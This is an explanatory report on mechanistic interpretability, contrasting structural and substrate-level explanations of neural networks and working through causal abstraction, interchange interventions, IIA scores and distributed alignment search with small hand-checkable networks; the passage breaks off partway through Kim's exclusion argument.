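# Structural and substrate-level explanations of what a neural network computes, and how to choose between them

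## The levels at which a neural network can be explained

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Such networks label photographs, translate text and answer questions in chat assistants. Engineers can write out every step of a trained network, but they usually cannot explain how those steps produce the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that seeks such explanations by studying the internal workings of networks.

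Researchers offer two kinds of explanation for what a neural network computes. A *structural explanation* accounts for the network's behaviour by an organisation that other architectures or materials could share, such as an algorithm, a geometry of internal states, or a pattern of dependence between parts. A *substrate-level explanation* depends on particular facts about whatever carries out the computation, and it may fail if those facts change. Both can be true of the same network. Even with evidence for an explanation, it is difficult to decide how widely it applies, whether to one set of weights, to every network trained on the same task, or to anything that performs the task.

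### Inside a network

The basic design is old. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe it as unchanged since the first networks: weighted links connect simple units, and each unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it. In symbols, a unit that receives the numbers x₁ to xₙ computes

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

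where the w's are the weights, b is a constant (the bias) and φ is a fixed rule, very often "keep the number if it is positive, otherwise put zero". The result h is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side form a layer, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. The architecture is the plan of the whole: how many layers there are, how wide they are and what feeds into what. Today's language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, in which information at one position in a text can direct attention to another position. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the inputs. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Large networks have billions or even trillions of weights.

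A network small enough to check by hand will serve for most of what follows. Its task is to report whether exactly one of two switches is on, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Here is one solution, the *counting network*:

p = max(0, x₁ + x₂), q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = p − 2q

With both switches on, p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is 0. With one on, p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 1. The *difference network* solves the same task in another way:

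r = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = r + s

The two have the same architecture, with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. Only the weights and biases differ.

### A ladder of descriptions

A single behaviour of a network can be correctly described in many ways. The table lists seven descriptions of one behaviour of the counting network, from most abstract to most concrete. For each, it gives a change at a more concrete level that leaves the description true.

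| Description | For the counting network | A change that leaves it true |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Output 1 when exactly one switch is on, otherwise 0 | Swapping in the difference network |
| Algorithm | Count the switches that are on, then subtract twice the excess over one | Doing the same sum with pencil and paper |
| Representations | p carries the count; q carries whether both are on | Doubling everything that feeds q and halving the weight on q's outgoing link |
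| Circuit | Units p and q with their links | Altering units elsewhere that play no part in this behaviour |
| Architecture and weights | Two inputs, two middle units, one output; the exact weights and biases | Storing the same weights in a wider number format |
| Number format and software | For example, 16-bit numbers and a particular multiplication routine | Moving to another chip that rounds and orders its sums identically |
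| Hardware | The transistors of a particular processor | Nothing lower on this ladder |

A *representation* is the pattern of activations by which a network carries information about its input. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which quantity feeds into which) that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The idea of a circuit is only useful in larger networks, because in a two-unit network the circuit is the whole network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the example of a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Most of the model lies outside this circuit, which handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

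The levels are not strictly ordered. Representations and circuits are at about the same level, since the first concerns what information is present and the second concerns which parts handle it. Even at the top level, a function is defined over some range of inputs. The counting and difference networks agree when each switch is either on or off. But if the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set to one half, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Whether the two networks "compute the same thing" therefore depends on which inputs we include.

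The *substrate* is whatever carries out the computation beneath the description in use, so the same thing can correctly be called structure in one description and substrate in another. When we describe a network by its counting algorithm, the weights are substrate, because other weights could do the same counting. For a chip designer, those weights are structure, because they form a pattern that many chips can hold, and the transistors are the substrate.

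A larger version of the counting network gives an example of a substrate-level explanation. Suppose it must count 5,000 switches, all on, by adding them one at a time in 16-bit floating point, a format that saves memory by keeping few digits. The total stops at 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049, and the standard rounding rule rounds each new sum back down to 2,048. Inspecting the algorithm would not reveal this failure, which disappears in a 32-bit format.

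Some writers on AI safety use "structural properties" in the opposite sense, to mean the low-level internals of a particular system (its weights, circuits and architecture). They then ask whether findings about those internals will still hold if the design changes. In this report, such findings are mostly substrate-level, and "structural" means the part that could still hold after such a change.

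### Marr's three levels, and where they fit badly

The best-known scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be analysed at three levels: *computational* (what problem it solves, and why), *algorithmic* (what representations and procedure it uses) and *implementation* (what physically realises them). Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) illustrate the scheme with sorting in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious. At the computational level, the task is to sort a list of names. Bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms for this task, and possible implementations include Python on a laptop and a person shuffling index cards. They also remark that the name "computational" is confusing, because that level doesn't describe how the computation is done.

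The scheme suits designed systems, where somebody chose the problem and wrote down the procedure. It fits trained networks less well, even at the top level. Marr's computational level describes a problem and its ideal solution, whereas the function on the top rung of the ladder is the mapping the network carries out, mistakes included. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from work by McCoy and colleagues. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Nothing in the problem of counting predicts that gap. The proposed explanation is that training rewarded the model for predicting the next piece of text, and "30" is presumably more common than "29" in ordinary writing. The analyst therefore has to choose which problem the system is solving,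 counting or text prediction, before the computational level can explain anything. The exact figures may not carry over to models newer than GPT-4, but analysts of those models still have to make this choice.

Specialists assign some of the same facts to different levels in the middle of the range. Ku and colleagues put weights, units and circuits at the implementation level, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) puts circuits and single neurons there too. Griffiths and colleagues instead assign the processes and representations inside a network to the algorithmic level. Thomas Griffiths co-wrote both that paper and the one by Ku and colleagues, so the difference can hardly come from rival schools. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) describe the implementation level as concerning how a system works "either physically or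 in software". One of their examples is a network that learns to choose actions. They place its learning algorithm at the algorithmic level and its architecture at the implementation level. That classification concerns how the network came about, not what it does once trained.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, attribute some of the confusion to the fact that Marr's levels become trivial when applied to a trained network without further interpretation. One can correctly call the activation vectors the representations and the forward pass the algorithm, but these labels don't explain what the vectors stand for or what procedure the arithmetic amounts to. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

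The bottom level has the opposite problem of covering too much. Architecture, weights, rounding rules, software libraries and silicon can all count as "implementation", even though an explanation may depend on only one of them. Chandaria and colleagues split the level into three for their own purposes. The ladder above splits it differently, because a network's weights, number format and chip change separately. Marr's scheme is still a useful reminder that these questions differ, but it does not settle which one a given finding answers.

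### Multiple realizability

Structural explanations rest on what philosophers call *multiple realizability*, the possibility that different lower-level arrangements carry out the same higher-level function or algorithm. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974) argued that very different physical materials can realise the same mental state, so no mental state is identical to any one physical kind. For example, if a person and an octopus can both be in pain, then pain is not identical to a particular event in human nerve tissue.

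Chandaria and colleagues give a modest version of the idea a mathematical form. Take the set of all implementation states, S_impl, the set of algorithmic states, S_alg, and the set of input-output functions, S_comp. A map g sends each implementation to the algorithm it runs, and a map h sends each algorithm to the function it computes:

g: S_impl → S_alg, h: S_alg → S_comp

Once the maps are fixed, a higher-level description can't change unless the lower-level one does. Philosophers say that the higher description *supervenes* on the lower. But both maps are many-to-one, so different lower-level descriptions can give the same higher-level one. For example, doubling what feeds into q in the counting network and halving the weight on its outgoing link changes the weights, but g still gives the same algorithm. Similarly, g gives different algorithms for the counting and difference networks,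 but h maps both to the same function, provided that the inputs are switches.

On this construction, multiple realizability follows easily because describing a system more coarsely just means grouping different fine-grained states together, as Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments are still needed to show whether two separately trained networks fall into the same group. The formalism also doesn't specify how to find g. A programmer who writes a sorting program knows which lines of code carry out which step, but a researcher studying a trained network has to propose such a map and then justify it. In current practice, this often means showing that the proposed algorithm and the network respond alike when researchers intervene on both, a relation known as causal abstraction.

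Evidence that several arrangements realise a function is not by itself evidence for substrate independence, the stronger claim that any material could realise it. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) give this caution, and Chandaria and colleagues adopt it. For example, one can count to five thousand with pencil marks or 32-bit numbers, but not by adding one at a time in the 16-bit format. In interpretability, a result that holds across three architectures supports a claim about those three and perhaps their near relatives. Extending the claim to "any system that performs this task" requires a separate argument.

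Chandaria and colleagues show that whether a simulation preserves a property depends on the level at which the property sits. Their examples are a simulated calculator, which really adds, and a simulated hurricane, which gets nobody wet. For neural networks, the division is often clear. The counting network keeps a running total, and so will anything else that runs the same algorithm. The time and electricity it takes to produce an answer also depend on the hardware, so a simulation may not preserve them.

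### Interventions and counterfactuals

Explanations at every level make claims about what depends on what, and observation alone seldom establishes such claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) illustrate this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* with ice cream sales and shark attacks. Ice cream sells better on days with more shark attacks, so someone who hears of an attack can predict good sales with some confidence, but neither causes the other. Hot weather brings people to the kiosk and into the sea.

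One could test this by closing the kiosks for a week, whatever the weather, and watching whether attacks fall. This is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, to see what follows. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, for instance that yesterday's swimmer would have met the shark even if the kiosks had stayed shut. Nobody can check that claim directly at the beach, because nobody can rerun yesterday with the kiosks shut.

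A researcher can run a neural network again on the same input, overwrite one activation midway and let the remaining steps run. Ku and colleagues compare a common form of this, activation patching, with the use of light to switch chosen neurons on and off in animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this is unusual in science, since the experimenter can intervene anywhere, with great precision, and repeat the run exactly. Exact repetition holds for the network as a mathematical object, but a physical machine may round differently or add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

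Interventions also allow a stricter use of the word "representation". Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), which unit r of the difference network illustrates. First, the unit must carry *information* about a property; r is 1 exactly when the first switch alone is on. Second, the network must *use* that information; forcing r to 0 when only the first switch is on wrongly changes the output to 0. Third, *misrepresentation* must be possible; forcing r to 1 when both switches are on makes the network output 1, as though the second switch were off. A classifier trained to read properties from activations can establish only the first criterion, and information that the network never uses does not explain its behaviour.

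### A correct account that explains little

The lowest-level and most complete explanation of why a network f gives output y on input x is the full record of the forward pass, with every multiplication and sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the *straightforward explanation*. They observe that it always exists and amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. For the counting network with both switches on, the record is: 1 + 1 = 2; 1 + 1 − 1 = 1; 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The record for a large language model is just as correct, but it contains billions of operations for each word or part of a word.

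*Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two authors, scores this record against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science and concludes that it is a valid explanation but not a good one. The record is causal, precise, accurate, consistent and open to refutation, and it leaves no gap between input and output. But it unifies nothing, because it treats every input separately, and it neither compresses anything nor yields new predictions. The paper also judges the record too easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight typically leaves the network's performance unchanged, which suggests that few of the recorded details matter.

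The scoring is the authors' judgement, and the weight they give to simplicity and fruitfulness is a proposal that others may reject. But the main complaint is easy to confirm, because the three lines of arithmetic above don't show what the network does when one switch is off. The full set of weights is more informative because one can use it to answer any such question, but only by running the network, not by understanding it. The phrase "it counts, then cancels the excess" covers all four cases.

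The best explanation also depends on what its user means to do with it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. An engineer who wants to know why one chip gives a slightly different output from another needs the step-by-step record, and the phrase about counting does not help her. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's (2025) remark that one can only interpret a network at some given scale of precision. They also argue that a trained network contains a single idealised explanation for researchers to recover, though whether there is one true decomposition remains in dispute.

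We can address a practical form of the problem without settling that dispute. *Which changes to a system should leave a given interpretation of it true?* The change might be retraining from a different random start, rescaling some weights, adopting another architecture, rounding to fewer digits or moving to a different chip. "It reports whether exactly one switch is on" should remain true when the difference network replaces the counting network. "It counts the switches" should remain true when q is rescaled, but not when the difference network replaces the counting network. "The weight from q to the output is −2" remains true when the network moves to another chip, but not when q is rescaled. Anyone who offers one of these as the explanation of the network without specifying which changes should leave it true has not established which observations would refute it.

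## How a proposed algorithm is tested against a network

The counting network and the difference network give the same answers, so a researcher who claims that a network counts has to look inside it. One way is to write the proposed algorithm as a small causal system, make matching interventions on that system and the network, and compare the results. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first guesses the algorithm and then searches for where the network carries it out. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for the algorithm and the network to match.

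### Two causal models of one task

A *causal model* consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. Once the inputs are set, applying the rules in order gives every variable a value. For a model M, Run(M) is the complete list of these values. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value.

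Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work with a task from psychology called *hierarchical equality*. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. If both pairs match, the answer is "yes", and it is also "yes" if neither does. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, pigeons have not so far, and some psychologists have argued that it calls for symbolic reasoning. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two verdicts. With four inputs A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, it reads:

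B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no")

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the inputs and activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums with their fixed rule φ. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network of thirteen variables for the same task:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

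v₁ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = max(0, u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = u₁ + u₂, v₄ = u₃ + u₄

y = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

The units u₁ and u₂ are the two middle units of the difference network, so their sum is 1 when the first two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The sum of u₃ and u₄ does the same for the second pair. An output of 0 means "yes" and any positive output means "no". If both pairs match, every unit is 0 and so is the output. If one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, v₁ and v₂ are 0, the weighted sum is −1.98, and the output is again 0. The last two weights must be negative because with +0.99, the output for two mismatched pairs would be 1.98, which wrongly means "no".

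The network therefore solves the task. It remains to show that it does so by way of B₁ and B₂.

### When an algorithm matches a network

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supplied the basic condition, which they call an *exact transformation*. Let L be the low-level model (here the network) and H the high-level model (here the algorithm). The condition needs two maps. The map τ turns a state of L into a state of H, and the map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, H is an exact transformation of L if

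τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where L_i is the network after that intervention. The left side means: intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The right side means: translate the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. The two routes must end in the same place. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for probability distributions, because their models include random influences, but a network whose arithmetic is fixed does not need that part.

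The map ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, must meet two further requirements. First, every intervention on the algorithm must correspond to at least one on the network; otherwise the algorithm would support claims about changes that nobody could make. Second, ω must preserve the order of interventions, so if one intervention on the network does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations.

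Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of a failure from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart on the account they cite. A diet that raises LDL can therefore harm the patient, while one that raises HDL by the same amount helps. Because raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, a model with total cholesterol as its only cause cannot satisfy the equation.

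Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained. If an algorithm is an exact transformation of a network, and the network is an exact transformation of the program that runs it, then the algorithm is an exact transformation of the program. In principle, a researcher could connect a structural claim to the hardware one level at a time, but the result is guaranteed only if every step is exact. For example, the algorithm "add one for each switch" is not an exact transformation of the 16-bit program that sticks at 2,048, unless the researcher excludes inputs with more than 2,048 switches on.

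The condition is still rather permissive, because Rubenstein and colleagues ask only that some suitable ω exist. Beckers and Halpern tightened it in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In their version, as restated by Sutter, Minder and colleagues in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), τ alone determines ω, so a researcher can't choose a convenient pairing of interventions after the fact. For example, fixing u₁ at 1 and u₂ at 0 counts as setting B₁ to 0 only if τ maps the network states that remain possible onto exactly the algorithm states where B₁ is 0.

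Beckers and Halpern also defined *constructive abstraction*, which requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. In the equality network, each A corresponds to the matching x, B₁ to u₁ and u₂, B₂ to u₃ and u₄, and C to y. Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction the cleanest of their notions, though they think weaker ones suit some applications better.

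*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such correspondence breaks down into three operations. The first ignores some variables, here v₁ to v₄. The second merges variables, so u₁ and u₂ become one variable with a pair of values. The third merges values, so (0, 0) becomes "same", while (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". This discards information that the algorithm does not use, namely which of the two objects was the 1.

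The correspondence holds only for states that some input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard's rule for B₁ checks whether u₁ and u₂ are equal. No input makes both of them 1, but if a researcher set them to 1 by hand, the rule would give "same". With a matching second pair, the algorithm's answer would be "yes", but the network would output 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". The rule must therefore leave such states out, which the definition permits because the maps need not cover every state.

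### Swapping part of one run into another

When an intervention takes its values from real runs, it never sets a single group of units to activations the network can't reach. An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of the group under study. She then runs the network on the base, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. She does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The table shows one such swap for B₁.

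| | Base run | Source run | Base run with u₁ and u₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁ to x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| u₁ to u₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| v₁ to v₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |

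Without the swap, the network outputs "no" on both inputs. After the swap it outputs "yes", because it combines a mismatch from the source with a mismatch from the base. The algorithm outputs "yes" for the same reason. A network that just repeated its output from one of the two runs would have output "no".

One successful swap proves little, so researchers count. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For one variable B, aligned with a group of units U, and a set X of inputs,

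IIA = (1/|X|²) × Σ [network's answer on b, with U taken from s = algorithm's answer on b, with B taken from s]

The sum runs over every base b and source s, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't. The equality network has sixteen possible inputs, so there are 256 swaps for B₁. The two answers agree for every swap, because the network's answer depends only on u₁ + u₂, which now comes from the source, and on u₃ + u₄, which still comes from the base. The IIA is therefore 100%.

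An alignment that is only partly right gives a lower IIA. If the researcher assumed that u₁ alone carried B₁ and left out u₂, the network would agree with the algorithm in 176 of the 256 swaps, or 69%. A swap that changes nothing would score 50%, because the source and the base have the same value of B₁ half the time. An IIA therefore has to be compared with the score of an empty hypothesis on the same task.

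IIA generalises ordinary accuracy. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap has no effect, and IIA reduces to the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect IIA, which means it has found a good solution that does not follow the proposed algorithm.

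### Describing the network's state differently

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote the equality network by hand, and its units correspond clearly to parts of the algorithm. Trained networks seldom have such a clear correspondence, because they usually spread each piece of information over many units and use each unit for several pieces.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. It has two middle units and no φ:

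h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the middle layer holds the two inputs rotated by that angle. A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four inputs.

Now suppose that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h₁ with the source's. Under the algorithm, the output should be "true", because the first input is now 1 and the second was already 1. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, or "false". The hypothesis fails, even though the network holds both inputs.

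The researcher can leave the network unchanged and describe and manipulate it in different coordinates. If she first turns the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. She swaps the first coordinate, turns the result forward again, and gets h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, which counts as "true", as predicted.

A *translation* re-describes a system through a one-to-one map to new variables, so it loses no information. Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation with grouping to define implementation. In their definition, a system L *implements* a computation H if a translation of L has H as a constructive abstraction. They call this relation *abstraction-under-translation*. Whether it holds depends on which translations the researcher allows, for instance only rotations, all linear maps, or any one-to-one map. Later work on networks uses the term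 *alignment map* for the function that re-describes the activations.

Another of their examples shows how much the class of maps matters. In this circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing. The circuit does not seem to compare two verdicts. But suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. These new variables keep all the information in the old ones, and B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Described this way, the circuit is the two-verdict algorithm. Intervening on the new variables is more complicated, however. To set B₁ to 0, the researcher must hold D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it is 1 when the third and fourth inputs differ and 0 when they match. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements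 the algorithm if the class of maps is wide enough to include this one, but they doubt that saying so explains much about how the circuit works.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and the number of possible alignments between an algorithm and a network is astronomically large. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks. If h_b and h_s are the activations of a layer on the base and the source, a swap in rotated coordinates produces

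h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

Here R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The network then computes an output from h′. Over many bases and sources, DAS adjusts R to reduce the difference between this output and the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so adjusting R changes only how the network is described.

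For the main test, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects not seen in training. They then compared three proposals about its first layer, using DAS and two methods that assign variables to ordinary neurons. One was a brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the other used the single-neuron assignment closest to the learned rotation. The entries are IIA scores, for which chance is about 0.50.

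| Proposed intermediate variables | Best learned rotation | Brute-force search over neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches (B₁ and B₂) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches (B₁ only) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Groups of neurons failed as causal variables, but a rotation revealed variables that behave as the two-verdict algorithm requires. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the network and the symbolic algorithm differ only in implementation. In this report's terms, they make a structural claim about the network and treat the particular neurons as substrate. The match holds only in the first layer. The two-verdict proposal's best score was 0.67 in the second layer and about chance in the third.

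The experiment does not rule out that some group of neurons would work. The brute-force search did not cover every possible group, since it reached 0.60 while the neurons closest to the rotation scored 0.73. The scores are also the best of three attempts, measured on the same examples that DAS used to fit the rotation. New examples would have been a stricter test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked whether DAS can find an algorithm where there is none by applying it to untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task only at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA. When the middle layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, the IIA rose because the search could exploit the large space of random mechanisms. The layers in the main experiment had only 16 or 32 units, so this effect is unlikely to explain the perfect score. But the check suggests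 that a perfect score would be weaker evidence in a very wide network.

A perfect score also leaves open how the network stores a variable. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, as in "a man in a taxi" and "a man in a car". DAS found a perfect match with an algorithm that stores whether the one word entails the other and whether the sentence contains a negation. When they searched inside the "entailment" variable, however, they could split it almost perfectly (0.98) into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same search inside the variable for whether the first pair is equal gave 0.51, so that network seems to have stored the relation itself.

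### Imperfect matches

Perfect matches are rare outside small tasks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability work on large language models as a search for *approximate* abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define this by replacing the equals sign in the matching condition with a score. The researcher chooses a measure of how similar two states are, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results, such as an average. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the results are averaged.

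The choice of summary can change the conclusion. Suppose a network handles ten shapes correctly, except that it treats the first pair as a match when that pair is a square followed by a diamond. If all 100 ordered pairs are equally common, swaps of B₁ agree with the two-verdict algorithm 99% of the time. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) takes the largest discrepancy over the interventions instead of the average. By that measure, the same network gets the worst possible result on the output, because one kind of swap gives the wrong answer. The maximum is more suitable than the average for someone who needs a guarantee rather than a summary of typical behaviour.

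We can make an algorithm fit this network exactly by redefining B₁ as "the shapes match, or they are a square followed by a diamond". Strictly, on the definition of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the network implements this revised algorithm and not the simple one. But they give reasons why the simple algorithm may explain more. It lets us say that the network answers wrongly because it misrepresents a square followed by a diamond as a match, whereas the revised algorithm makes that answer correct, so nothing in the network misrepresents anything. If the larger system treats such answers as errors and corrects them, the simple algorithm also describes the behavior the corrections move the network towards. Simpler algorithms may also predict better on new cases.

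This last reason is a conjecture about networks that needs checking case by case. Anyone who wants to know when this network will fail needs the exception that the simple account leaves out.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proved that when a high-level model approximates a low-level one, there is a slightly different low-level model that it matches exactly. This holds if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and the two models satisfy a basic consistency condition. In the example, the slightly different model would be a repaired network that tells squares from diamonds. The simple algorithm describes the repaired network exactly and the real one approximately, and its usefulness depends on how often the difference between them matters.

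### What the researcher has to choose

A high IIA shows that the network's answers agree with a stated algorithm's answers over a stated set of inputs and swaps. This is much stronger evidence than agreement on ordinary inputs, because the algorithm also has to predict the answers to combinations the researcher made up. But several parts of the test come from the researcher, not the network.

The researcher has to propose the algorithm, because DAS only scores proposals. A score of 0.99 for "whether the first pair matches" is compatible with a score of 1.00 for both verdicts. The one-verdict algorithm is a coarser version of the two-verdict one, with the second comparison folded into the final step, so a network that implements the detailed version also implements the coarse one. The researcher also chooses the layer and the number of coordinates to assign to each variable. In the equality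 experiment, one coordinate per variable gave a score of at most 0.88, and eight gave 1.00. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, a later version of the method that learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

The researcher also chooses the low-level model. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress that implementation, as they define it, relates two causal models, so any claim about a physical object must begin with a mathematical model of that object. If the researcher models the network with exact real numbers, a perfect IIA in that model shows nothing about rounding or the chip. To test claims about those, the researcher would have to include them among the variables of L.

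The inputs matter because DAS fits the rotation to particular examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a causal variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs the researcher used to find it, and they expect this worry to grow as search methods become more powerful.

The least settled choice is which class of alignment maps to allow. Most studies allow only rotations or other linear maps, partly because the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so the network can easily read any information that a linear map can isolate. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some small networks are known to store information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow every one-to-one map. An IIA is therefore informative only if the reader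 also knows which class of maps the study allowed.

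## Causes and counterfactuals at different levels

Suppose a researcher has chosen a class of alignment maps and found a perfect match between the two-verdict algorithm and the equality network. She can now give two causes for the network's answering "no" on a given input: it registered a mismatch in the first pair, and units u₁ and u₂ held the values 1 and 0. The first explanation is structural and would apply to many other networks, while the second cites a particular state of this one. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether both can be right, mostly when discussing minds and brains. Much of the disagreement is about which counterfactuals a cause has to support.

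### Causes as difference-makers

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) gives a minimal interventionist condition for causation: X causes Y, in given background conditions, if some intervention that changes X from one value to another would also change Y.

Both explanations pass the test. If the second pair matches and the researcher changes (u₁, u₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the output falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". In the algorithm's terms, she has changed B₁ from "different" to "same", which also changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

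The condition is weak because it requires only *some* intervention. Woodward also considers a stricter version, in which every intervention that makes the stated change in X must have the same effect on Y. "The units hold (1, 0) rather than anything else" fails the stricter test, because changing them to (0, 1) leaves the answer at "no". Woodward regards the two versions as alternative ways of clarifying causal language and mostly works with the weaker one. On that version, explanations at several levels can all cite genuine causes, and the choice between them depends on how many "what if things had been different?" questions each answers.

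### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim denied that higher-level causes survive so easily. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out his argument for mental states and brains, and it carries over to networks in three steps:

1. The activations (1, 0), together with the weights and the other activations, suffice for the answer "no".
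2. The fact that the network registered a mismatch supervenes on those activations, so it cannot change unless they do.
3. If one property suffices for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. This is the *exclusion principle*.

It follows that the mismatch causes nothing, and the algorithm is at best a convenient summary of what the activations do.

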